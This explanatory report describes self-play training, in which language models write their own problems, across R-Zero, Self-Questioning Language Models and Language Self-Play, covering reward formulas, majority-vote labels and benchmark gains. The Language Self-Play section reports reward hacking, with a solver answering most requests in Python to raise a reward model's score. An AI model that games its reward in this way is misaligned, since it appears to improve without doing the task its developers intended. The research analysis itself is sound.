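# Language models that write their own training problems: R-Zero, Self-Questioning Language Models and Language Self-Play

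## Training a language model on problems it writes itself

In self-play training, a language model writes problems and then learns by solving them. One copy or role of the model, the proposer, writes the problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model according to how the attempts score. Nobody supplies the problems or an answer key. Three research groups published systems of this kind in August and September 2025: Self-Questioning Language Models, R-Zero and Language Self-Play.

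One reason to train a language model on problems it writes itself is cost, since skilled people take a long time to write good problems with reliable answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a more speculative reason in *Absolute Zero*: a system that has surpassed humans may have little left to learn from tasks they write. Game-playing programs escaped that limit by playing against themselves. The systems in this report test whether language models can do the same, and keep doing it.

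### Learning from checkable answers

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

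For mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward. It compares the model's final number with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This outside check is called a verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method needs no worked solutions and lets the model work out its own method of solving each problem, but someone still has to assemble the questions and final answers.

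Much of this work relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trained a second network, usually about as large as the language model itself, to predict how well an attempt would score, and used that prediction as the bar to clear. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one with the average of its group:

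advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If five attempts score 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training raises the probability of the first two attempts and lowers that of the other three. Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so when the model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning, training reinforces the bad reasoning too. To keep the model from changing too fast, training caps how much an update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

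If all five attempts score 1, or all five score 0, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. Researchers in this area therefore want problems of medium difficulty. When the solver has a 95% chance of getting a problem right, about 77% of groups have five identical scores. At a success rate of 50%, only about 6% do.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for preferring problems that the solver gets right 50% of the time. Drawing on earlier work, it puts a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and an optimal one. The bound is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's success rate, so it is highest at 50%. This guarantees some room for learning at 50%, but because it is only a lower bound, it doesn't show that a problem with a 20% success rate offers less.

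### A vote in place of an answer key

A model that writes its own problems has no answer key. The usual substitute is a majority vote. The model attempts each problem many times, and training treats the most frequent final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. That answer is the majority-vote label (many papers say pseudo-label), and the share of attempts that match it is the agreement rate. The agreement rate measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

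In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (April 2025) used this reward on existing questions with the answers withheld. They sampled 64 attempts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Most of the models they tried improved, even though the vote is often wrong on hard questions.

Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label can still give many attempts the right score, which they call a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the true answer is 12 and five attempts give 7, 7, 9, 4 and 11. The vote makes 7 the label, so the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The three zeros are right because 9, 4 and 11 are also wrong answers. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the majority labels of one 7-billion-parameter model were initially right 37% of the time, while 92% of the individual scores were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few of them matched the wrong label.

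That 92% makes the vote look somewhat better than it is, because an update can push the model towards a wrong answer even when most attempts are scored correctly. With a true answer key, all five attempts in the example would have scored 0 and GRPO would not have changed the model. With the vote, both 7s receive +1.22 and the model moves towards that wrong answer.

Sampling more votes helps only when the model's most likely answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The first is that a small sample may elect an answer other than the model's most likely one. This error shrinks exponentially as votes are added. The second is that the model's most likely answer may be wrong, which more votes cannot correct. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks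 the right one 40% of the time, five votes elect the wrong answer about 68% of the time and 101 votes about 98% of the time. Without outside information, the system cannot detect that a confident majority is wrong.

### From Go to self-written tasks

Programs have learned checkers, backgammon and Go by self-play, which means playing against versions of themselves. The rules determine who won, so every game yields a correct reward without a human referee. The opponent also gets stronger as the player does.

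Both sides do the same job in those games, but setting problems and solving them are different jobs, so they call for an asymmetric version of self-play. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, divided one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying it out. In a small maze, for instance, Alice flips a light switch, opens a door and stops. Bob must then undo those changes or, if the maze resets, repeat them. Bob loses reward for each step taken. Alice gains reward when Bob takes longer than Alice did, and since Alice's own steps count against that gain, Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. The tasks get harder as Bob improves, which creates a curriculum that nobody has to design.

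*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) scaled the scheme up at OpenAI with a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, with small adjustments to discourage invalid arrangements. Alice's movements always show at least one way to reach the goal, so when Bob fails, he also learns by imitating them.

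When a language model writes its own problem, it isn't guaranteed to have a correct answer to train on. It can write an equation with no solution, or a sound problem that it cannot solve. In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University ensured correct answers by limiting the model to programming tasks and running Python to get the answers.

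Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, builds each task from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Say the program sorts a list and adds the two smallest numbers, the input is [5, 1, 3] and the output is 4. Hiding one part at a time gives three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any list that gives 4 counts, because the check is to run the program on the proposed input.
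- In induction, the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description and writes the program. Further pairs, which it has not seen, test the result.

For deduction and abduction, the model proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program on the input, rejects it if it crashes or calls a blocked package, and runs it twice to filter out random behaviour. Each remaining task has a correct output because Python computed it. For induction, the model takes an earlier program and proposes new inputs and a description, and Python again computes the outputs. The solver then attempts the tasks. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. One model with shared weights plays both roles under different prompts. The training algorithm is related to GRPO, but it compares rewards within each combination of role and task type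 instead of among attempts at a single problem. Training started from one example program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues note that this program was optional.

The price is that every task must be something a computer can execute.

### The three systems of 2025

The three systems that followed all try to go beyond executable code.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, published in August 2025, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University give the proposer one prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic or algebra word problems. They do not use the proposer's answers as the answer key because proposer and solver share weights in their experiments, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. For arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, they use the majority vote. For programming, where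 checking is easier, the proposer writes five unit tests along with each problem. These tests are a weaker guarantee than the Python outputs in Absolute Zero because the same model writes them. If it writes a wrong test, the solver loses reward for a correct program.

R-Zero, also from August 2025, is by Huang and colleagues at Tencent AI Seattle Lab, Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Maryland and the University of Texas at Dallas. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. R-Zero makes two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately with GRPO. In each iteration, the proposer first trains against a frozen solver, then writes a large batch of mathematics questions. The solver's most common answer to each question becomes its label, and the solver trains on a filtered selection of the questions. The next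 iteration starts with the updated pair.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues, from Meta Superintelligence Labs and the University of California, Berkeley, describe Language Self-Play in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, dated 2 September 2025. Of the three systems, it moves furthest from checkable answers, because it trains a model to follow instructions in general, such as requests to explain, plan or draft something. These requests have no single right answer that a vote could identify, so a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of responses, replaces the verifier. One model again plays both roles, and the proposer is called the Challenger, as in R-Zero. The method subtracts the group's average score, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 would give advantages of +0.6 and −0.4.

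### What "without data" leaves in

All three papers describe their training as free of data in some form. R-Zero has "zero data" in its title, Language Self-Play has "data-free", and Self-Questioning Language Models claims to need no curated training dataset. This is accurate in the narrow sense that no human-written problems or answers enter the training set during self-play, but human material enters elsewhere.

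| | Self-Questioning Language Models | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained, then instruction-tuned (mainly Qwen2.5, 3B) | Pretrained base models (Qwen3 and OctoThinker, 3B to 8B) | Pretrained, then instruction-tuned (Llama 3.2, 3B) |
| Hand-written prompts | One proposer prompt per topic | A proposer prompt and a solver prompt | A proposer prompt and a seven-point scoring prompt |
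| Reward model trained on curated preference data | No | No | Yes |

The starting model is by far the largest human contribution to these systems. The solver learned any mathematics it can do in the first round from text that people wrote. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the zero-data regime as starting from "nothing but a base model". Of the three systems, only R-Zero fits that description. The other two start from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, which normally uses curated examples and human preferences.

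The prompts include human judgments about what is worth practising. In R-Zero, the proposer is prompted to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and is given a list of fields of mathematics to draw on. Chen and colleagues had to revise their prompts by hand to keep the problems in range and the output in a usable format, which they count among their method's main limitations. They also report the best test accuracy that a model reached during 100 training steps, so the test's labelled answers helped to determine which version of the model they reported.

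Of the three methods, Language Self-Play is the most directly tied to human judgment. Its reward model was trained on curated comparisons between responses and scores every answer the solver gives, so human preferences influence each training step even though people write none of the instructions. Kuba and colleagues accept that where no verifiable reward exists, the quality of the reward model's scores limits how good the trained model can become.

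## How the three systems reward questions and answers

In all three systems, the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models reward questions of medium difficulty. For most tasks, they estimate difficulty from how much the solver's attempts agree. Language Self-Play rewards questions that the solver answers badly.

### R-Zero

The frozen solver attempts each of the proposer's questions 10 times. If *p* is the agreement rate, the question earns

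reward = 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts give the most frequent answer, and it falls by 0.2 for each attempt above or below five. At least one attempt always gives the most frequent answer, so the agreement rate is never below 0.1. A question on which all ten attempts differ therefore earns 0.2, the same as one on which nine agree. The proposer's prompt also asks for a final answer, but neither role's reward uses it.

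With this reward alone, the proposer could write one good question over and over, so R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups similar questions in a batch into clusters using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Each question's penalty is its cluster's size divided by the batch size.

Suppose eight of ten attempts at a question give the same answer, which gives it a reward of 0.4, and its cluster holds 16 of the 128 questions in the batch. The penalty is 16/128 = 0.125, which leaves a score of 0.275. If the penalty is larger than the reward, the question gets 0. Any output that does not mark off the question in the required format also gets 0. GRPO compares questions in groups of four, so a score of 0.275 makes a question more likely only if the other three average less.

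BLEU measures wording, not mathematical content. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by R-Zero's first author, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the kind of exercise. R-Zero's clustering had split the most common kind into 22 clusters. Such splitting makes the penalty very weak. If 44 questions in a batch of 128 are variants of one exercise, each question's reward falls by about 0.34 when they form a single cluster, but by less than 0.02 when they form 22 clusters of two.

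After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver attempts each one 10 times, and R-Zero keeps the questions on which 3 to 7 attempts agree.

| Attempts that agree, out of 10 | Proposer's reward before the penalty | Used to train the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | Yes |
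| 8 | 0.4 | No |
| 9 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 0 | No |

The example question, with eight agreeing attempts, earns the proposer some reward but would be filtered out before reaching the solver. Huang and colleagues use the filter to remove questions that are too easy or too hard. They say it also checks quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable.

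The solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. It attempts each question five times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. The solver produced these labels before the 15 steps began, and they stay fixed during training.

The lower bound behind the 50% target comes from the variance of the solver's reward, which is *p*(1 − *p*). In full, it is

*D* ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / (2*β*²)

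Here *D* is the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the current solver and an optimal one, and *β* is a constant that controls how strongly training preserves variety in the answers. The bound falls off slowly on either side of 50%. At *p* = 0.8 it is at 64% of its maximum, while R-Zero's reward has dropped to 40%. The argument therefore supports the location of the peak but not the steepness of R-Zero's slope. It also doesn't show that the solver learns correct answers. The solver is rewarded for matching the vote, so the "optimal" solver in the inequality is the one that best reproduces the voted answers, right or wrong.

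Some evidence also counts against the 50% target. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) put the same formula into the Absolute Zero Reasoner, where Python supplies the correct answers, and final accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of the system. One test in a different system doesn't settle whether the target helps R-Zero, but it suggests that the variance argument is a weak guide to what works.

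Later papers that build on R-Zero describe slightly different settings. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) gives the proposer's reward as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is half the published formula. The repetition penalty stays the same size, so it counts for twice as much, and the question in the example would earn 0.075 instead of 0.275. Halving the penalty too would cancel this effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The paper also lists 6 proposer steps and 20 solver steps as the official schedule. Li and colleagues describe a filter that lets through questions with up to eight agreeing attempts, and a solver reward of 0.9 for matching the label plus 0.1 for correct formatting. Anyone who compares reruns of R-Zero should check which settings each one used.

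### Self-Questioning Language Models

Chen and colleagues choose between the majority vote and unit tests according to the generator-verifier gap, the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct answer and how hard it is to check one. The gap is small for arithmetic, because the obvious way to check that 563 + 247 − 189 is 621 is to redo the calculation. It is often large for programming, because anyone can run a sorting program and see whether the output is in order.

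Where the gap is small, the solver makes four attempts at each problem and earns the majority-vote reward. The proposer's reward is all or nothing:

- If two or three attempts agree, the proposer earns 1.
- If all four agree, the problem is too easy and earns 0.
- If all four differ, the problem is too hard and earns 0.

Self-Questioning Language Models has no sliding scale for rewards and no repetition penalty. To keep the problems varied, it relies on the proposer writing them one at a time as training goes on. The vote uses the same four attempts that training then scores, so the labels change along with the solver, whereas R-Zero fixes them for a whole round.

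Each training step uses a batch size of 64, and the proposer's reward is included in the update only every fifth step. Chen and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the proposer may not learn to write interesting problems if it is updated less often, while more frequent updates leave the solver little time to improve on each set of problems. Because both roles share weights, the solver's updates also change the model that writes the problems, even between proposer updates.

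The published samples show the arithmetic getting harder. At the start of training the proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189. At step 10 it wrote 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, which the solver correctly worked out as 556. At step 20 it wrote

384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the whole number 3, and answered 235. The correct answer is about 235.69. Chen and colleagues do not report the other attempts' answers to this problem, so either answer may have won the vote. Suppose three of the four attempts dropped the decimals and one did not. The label would be 235, so the three wrong attempts would earn 1 and the correct one would earn 0. The proposer would also earn 1, because a problem counts as medium difficulty when three of the four answers match.

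For programming, the solver earns the fraction of the proposer's five unit tests that its program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of the tests, and 0 otherwise. This can reward the proposer for writing a faulty test, because the fault can make an easy problem look like one of medium difficulty. Suppose the solver writes a correct program and one of the five tests is wrong. The program passes the other four, so the solver earns 0.8 and the proposer earns 1. If all five tests had been right, the program would have passed them all and the proposer would have earned 0.

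The programming samples still progress sensibly. The first task is to square every number in a list, the one at step 10 is to sum the even numbers, and the one at step 20 is to find the length of the longest run of consecutive list elements with no repeats.

### Language Self-Play

In Language Self-Play, a reward model scores the solver's answer. Training pushes the solver to raise that score and the proposer to lower it, which makes this a minimax game. In its basic form, which Kuba and colleagues call LSP-Zero, the game is also zero-sum, meaning that one role's gain is the other's loss.

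At each step, the model writes several questions and answers each of them several times. The solver's answers compete with other answers to the same question, as in GRPO. For the proposer, the comparison is between questions:

proposer's advantage = average over all questions − average for this question

If three questions have average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the overall average is 0.6 and their advantages are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Training makes the question that scored 0.4 more likely and the one that scored 0.8 less likely. A single update to the shared weights combines the solver's and proposer's parts, so the two are not trained in separate phases as they are in R-Zero. There is also no filter, so the solver trains on whatever the proposer writes.

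This formula sets no limit on how hard a question can be. A hopelessly hard question earns the proposer the highest reward in LSP-Zero, compared with 0.2 in R-Zero and nothing in Self-Questioning Language Models. The main restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which Kuba and colleagues say also discourages the proposer from writing meaningless strings of text.

In some of their experiments this was not enough, and the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the solver began answering most requests in Python, even where code was clearly no help. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving how well the model does the task. Kuba and colleagues had used that reward model for much of their development work, but found that higher scores from it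 did not lead to better benchmark results under any of the training methods they tried. For the published comparisons they used Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found very reliable.

The full version of Language Self-Play also adds a quality score to both rewards. The reference copy rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met. Two criteria concern the question: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the answer, such as whether it covers the core of the question and whether the user would like its style. The solver's reward becomes the reward model's score plus the quality score. The proposer's reward becomes the average quality score minus the average score from the reward model. Both rewards now rise with the quality score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report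 that with this addition they could continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

The addition lowers the reward for nonsense questions, but it also rewards the proposer for two things that partly conflict. Since five of the seven points depend on the answer, the proposer scores highest when the reference copy rates the answers highly and the reward model rates them poorly. Some of these questions will be clear requests that the solver answers badly in ways the reference copy fails to detect. Others will be questions where the two models score answers by different standards. The reference copy is the model as it was before self-play, so its ratings add no outside knowledge.

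Three published examples illustrate how the proposer's prompts changed during training. After 500 iterations, the proposer asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects. After 1,000, it asked for steps to build a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank and surface by itself after 20 minutes. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with its own syntax and no external dependencies, in under 1,000 characters.

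Three examples can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the incentive. The classroom question has a good answer, but the later prompts combine many constraints that probably no answer can meet. The solver wrote that the submarine might be impossible, then offered a design anyway. It also gave the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times.

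### What an agreement rate of 50% can mean

When there is no reward model and no code to run, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models use agreement among the model's attempts to judge both the question and the answer. If five of ten attempts agree, the problem may be sound but hard, with five correct answers and five different wrong ones. The five matching attempts may also have made the same mistake, or the question may have no single answer.

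R-Zero can reward ambiguous questions, such as "A right triangle has sides of length 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" The answer is 5 if the two given sides meet at the right angle, or √7 if the side of length 4 is the longest. If five of the solver's ten attempts give 5, four give √7 and one contains an error, R-Zero would give the question its highest reward before the repetition penalty, pass it through the filter and label it 5. The solver would then learn to prefer one reading over another that is just as good.

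Invalid questions are common in R-Zero's training data. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and classify 1,317 of them in the sets that R-Zero's solver had trained on over five rounds. About 29% contained a contradiction, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information.

The filter made the problem worse, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to improve quality. In the fifth round, 39.5% of a sample of the proposer's questions were valid before filtering, compared with only 27.6% of those that passed the filter. This is probably because the solver's answers to valid questions often agree, so the filter discards those questions as too easy. Huang and colleagues may still be right about very low agreement, but a question with two plausible readings tends to produce moderate agreement, so the filter keeps it.

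*RISE* (2026) raises the same concern about models that answer questions about images. If the proposer's only goal is to reach the limit of the solver's ability, it may write "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions", including some that cannot be answered from the image. *RISE* therefore separately checks whether each question is valid and includes the result in the proposer's reward.

High agreement can also be misleading. Selvendran and Zhang point out that a question may look easy only because it suits one model's learned biases. Suppose a solver built on Qwen gives one answer in all ten attempts, and a Llama model gives another in all ten of its attempts. If the question has one correct answer, at least one model is wrong every time. R-Zero uses only its own solver's answers, so it would give the question a reward of 0 and discard it as too easy.

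## How much the models improved, and what produced the gains

All three systems raised the scores of small language models by roughly 2 to 16 percentage points on the tests their papers emphasise. Training the proposer accounts for less of the gains than the papers suggest. Much of the rest may come from models making better use of abilities they already had.

### The reported scores

Huang and colleagues averaged R-Zero's accuracy over seven maths tests, which range from grade-school word problems to AIME competition papers. GPT-4o compared each final answer with the answer key. The figures changed between versions of the paper:

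| Starting model | Version | Before | Untrained proposer | After R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Latest | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Earlier | 42.58 | 44.36 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Latest | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Earlier | 49.18 | 51.87 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Earlier | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Earlier | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

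In the latest version, the 4B Qwen model gains 7.4 points on average and the 8B model 5.1. The OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gain only 2.7 and 2.1. Results vary widely between tests. In the earlier version, the 4B model gains 14.7 points on Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, but loses 1.9 on AIME 2025.

The latest version of the R-Zero paper also compares the method with training on human-labelled problems and finds that the two perform nearly equally well. A model that went through R-Zero and then trained on a labelled maths dataset scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled data. The first model also had more training in total, so the self-written problems may not account for the whole gain.

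The abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points for the 4B model on "general-domain reasoning benchmarks", which would mean that practising maths helped with other subjects too. The latest table shows a smaller gain of 4.81 points, from 26.34 to 31.15. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which cover many academic subjects, and BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

The 7.54 comes from an earlier table, whose overall average included the maths score. The three general tests alone rose by 7.89 points in that table, so leaving maths out doesn't explain the drop. The main cause is the untrained model's MMLU-Pro score, which was 37.38 in the earlier table and is 50.58 in the latest. Updating that score alone cuts the gain from 7.89 to 3.49 points, and changes to the scores after training bring it back up to 4.81. The untrained model cannot have improved between versions, so the 13-point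 difference must come from how the researchers ran or marked the test.

An independent rerun by Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, supports the smaller figure. They measured 55.13 on MMLU-Pro for the same untrained model, and R-Zero raised the average of the three general tests by 2.5 points. Maths scores in their rerun rose by 2.3 points for the 4B model and 8.8 for the 8B model. The 8B gain is so large partly because the untrained 8B model scored only 44.13 in their tests, compared with 48.64 in Huang and colleagues' latest version. Two later papers, one on J-Zero and one on vocabulary dropout, reran R-Zero or a modified version and found maths gains between 0.5 and 8.2 points.

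Chen and colleagues tested Self-Questioning Language Models on one skill at a time. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for maths and the coding version of the same model for programming. The two middle columns show simpler forms of the training:

| Test | Before | Reward for format only | Proposer never updated | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 problems) | 79.1% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
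| Linear equations (100 problems) | 44.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming (123 problems) | 32.0% | Not tested | 34.3% | 39.1% |

The figure for each trained model is the average of the best test scores from each of three runs. Using the best scores means that luck can raise the figure, especially on the two small tests. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 5 points.

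The format-only run is therefore a fairer baseline than the starting model, because it had the same chance of a lucky step. In that run, the solver earned its reward for any answer in the required form. On linear equations, this produced 11.3 points of the 16-point gain, and using the majority vote instead added the other 4.7 points, or about five questions. On multiplication, the format reward accounted for only 3.5 of the 15.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning improved, which the multiplication result supports much better than the equations result does.

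Kuba and colleagues tested Language Self-Play on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4o judging the trained model's answers against the base model's. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. A win rate below 50% can still be an improvement because some comparisons end in ties. The researchers used one third as their baseline, assuming that a model compared with itself would win, tie and lose equally often.

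That line looks more like a convention than a measurement. Kuba and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so a model compared with itself might mostly tie. They also report wins without separating ties from losses, so the 40.6% doesn't show that the trained model won more often than it lost.

To compare self-play with ordinary training, Kuba and colleagues used GRPO and the same reward model to train another copy of the model on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. That copy won 40.9% of its comparisons, so the instructions that the model wrote for itself were about as useful as Alpaca's.

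Adding Language Self-Play after the Alpaca training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. Adding LSP-Zero instead, which lacks the quality score, lowered it to 40.0%. Most of the increase from Language Self-Play came from the 80 conversational prompts in the Vicuna part of the test, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. That added 14 wins, out of a net increase of about 18 on the whole test. Performance fell on the Koala part, which contains the kind of requests people type into chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because the proposer writes structured questions.

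### Does training the proposer matter?

R-Zero's solver improves even when it trains on questions from an untrained proposer. In the latest version of the paper, this baseline achieves a third of the full gain for the 4B model and two thirds for the 8B model. Huang and colleagues compare the baseline with R-Zero's first round. In the earlier version, training the proposer adds 3.7 points for the 4B model and 1.5 for the 8B model, but only 0.25 and 0.8 for the two OctoThinker models.

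Much of the trained proposer's advantage at 4B depends on the variety of its questions. Without the repetition penalty, the solver trained on those questions scored 45.76, which is 2.3 points lower than with the penalty and only 1.4 higher than with the untrained proposer.

Deng and colleagues ran the comparison for three full rounds, and the advantage almost disappeared. They also tested their own method, Direct Self-Evolving Optimization (DEO), which never trains a proposer:

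| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.42 | 27.50 | 25.94 | 28.30 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.63 | 45.68 | 45.93 | 47.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.13 | 51.78 | 52.88 | 53.60 |

R-Zero scores 0.25 points higher than the untrained proposer on the 4B Qwen model and 1.1 higher on the 8B, but 1.6 lower on OctoThinker-3B. The AIME tests have 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on one of them raises the seven-test average by 0.48 points, which is more than the 4B difference. On both Qwen models, R-Zero also had the advantage of drawing on a larger pool of questions than the 2,000 per round that the untrained proposer wrote.

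DEO searches for suitable questions instead of training a model to write them. In each round, a frozen model writes 2,000 questions and proposes up to five rewrites of each. The solver attempts every rewrite several times, and DEO scores it much as R-Zero scores a question. If the score changes by Δ, the rewrite replaces the current question with probability

min(1, exp(Δ/*β*))

The search always accepts a rewrite that scores at least as well, and sometimes accepts one that scores worse so that it doesn't get stuck. The constant *β* controls how often it accepts a worse one.

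With the 4B model, this raised the share of questions in the useful range of agreement from 51% to 69%. DEO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher than the untrained proposer and took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero. Choosing questions by difficulty seems to help a little, but it doesn't require a trained proposer.

Because the question writer stays frozen, it can be a stronger model than the solver. Deng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the questions, and the 4B solver still labeled them by vote. The average rose from 47.57 to 49.60. Almost all of the gain comes from AIME 2024, where the solver answered six questions correctly instead of two, so the result is weak evidence that a better question writer helps.

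The evidence from Self-Questioning Language Models is just as ambiguous. Compared with updating the proposer every five steps, never updating it lowered scores by 1.4 points on multiplication, 3.7 on linear equations and 4.8 on Codeforces. But updating it every ten steps gave lower scores on linear equations and Codeforces than never updating it. This erratic pattern suggests that much of the difference is noise. The "never updated" proposer also still changes during training, because it shares weights with the solver.

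Chen and colleagues also had the model write all 6,400 arithmetic questions before training. These were less varied than questions written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

The clearest result in favour of training the proposer comes from Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*. They trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. It earns more when the solver fails. Averaged over seven question-answering tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored:

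- 41.5 before training
- 41.7 after training only the proposer
- 44.2 after training only the solver
- 49.5 after training both

With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Its scores on two of the tests rose and then fell, which Lu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to questions that had stopped getting harder.

Search Self-play also has a check that R-Zero lacks. Before a question enters training, the solver must reach the known answer using the documents that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones. This removes many questions that are faulty or don't lead to the intended answer. When Lu and colleagues dropped the check, training both roles barely improved the model. Its average rose from 48.2 to 49.5 on the three simpler tests and from 36.5 to 36.7 on the four that require several steps.

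A proposer that learns to write harder questions helps when the answers stay correct. In R-Zero, harder questions also make the vote less reliable, which can cancel the benefit and may explain why the results disagree. Search Self-play takes its known answers from public training sets, so its gains are not evidence for training without human data.

Even with reliable answers, choosing tasks by difficulty may not help. In *A-RSI*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image-and-text model on tasks from a fixed library of programs, which also computed the answers. The model averaged 60.29 across eleven tests when trained on new tasks drawn at random, but 58.39 when trained on tasks from a band of difficulty considered "learnable". New tasks did help, as a model that received them reached 60.40, compared with 58.35 for one that kept practising on the old set. Each figure comes from a single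 training run.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

A model can score higher without learning to solve anything new. Suppose it solves one problem on 40% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 21% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have an 87% chance of solving the second, which the trained model would never solve. Researchers call this sharpening, and they test for it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

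*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* applied this test to 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, using programming problems and AIME. The trained models did better than the base models when *k* was small but worse when it was large. Sharpening would produce this pattern, although the deficit at large *k* was not statistically significant. The models' output entropy also fell during training, as they concentrated their probability on fewer continuations.

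The paper also gives a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce answers the model produces. If the base model has zero probability of producing a correct answer to some problem, no attempt earns the reward and the probability stays at zero.

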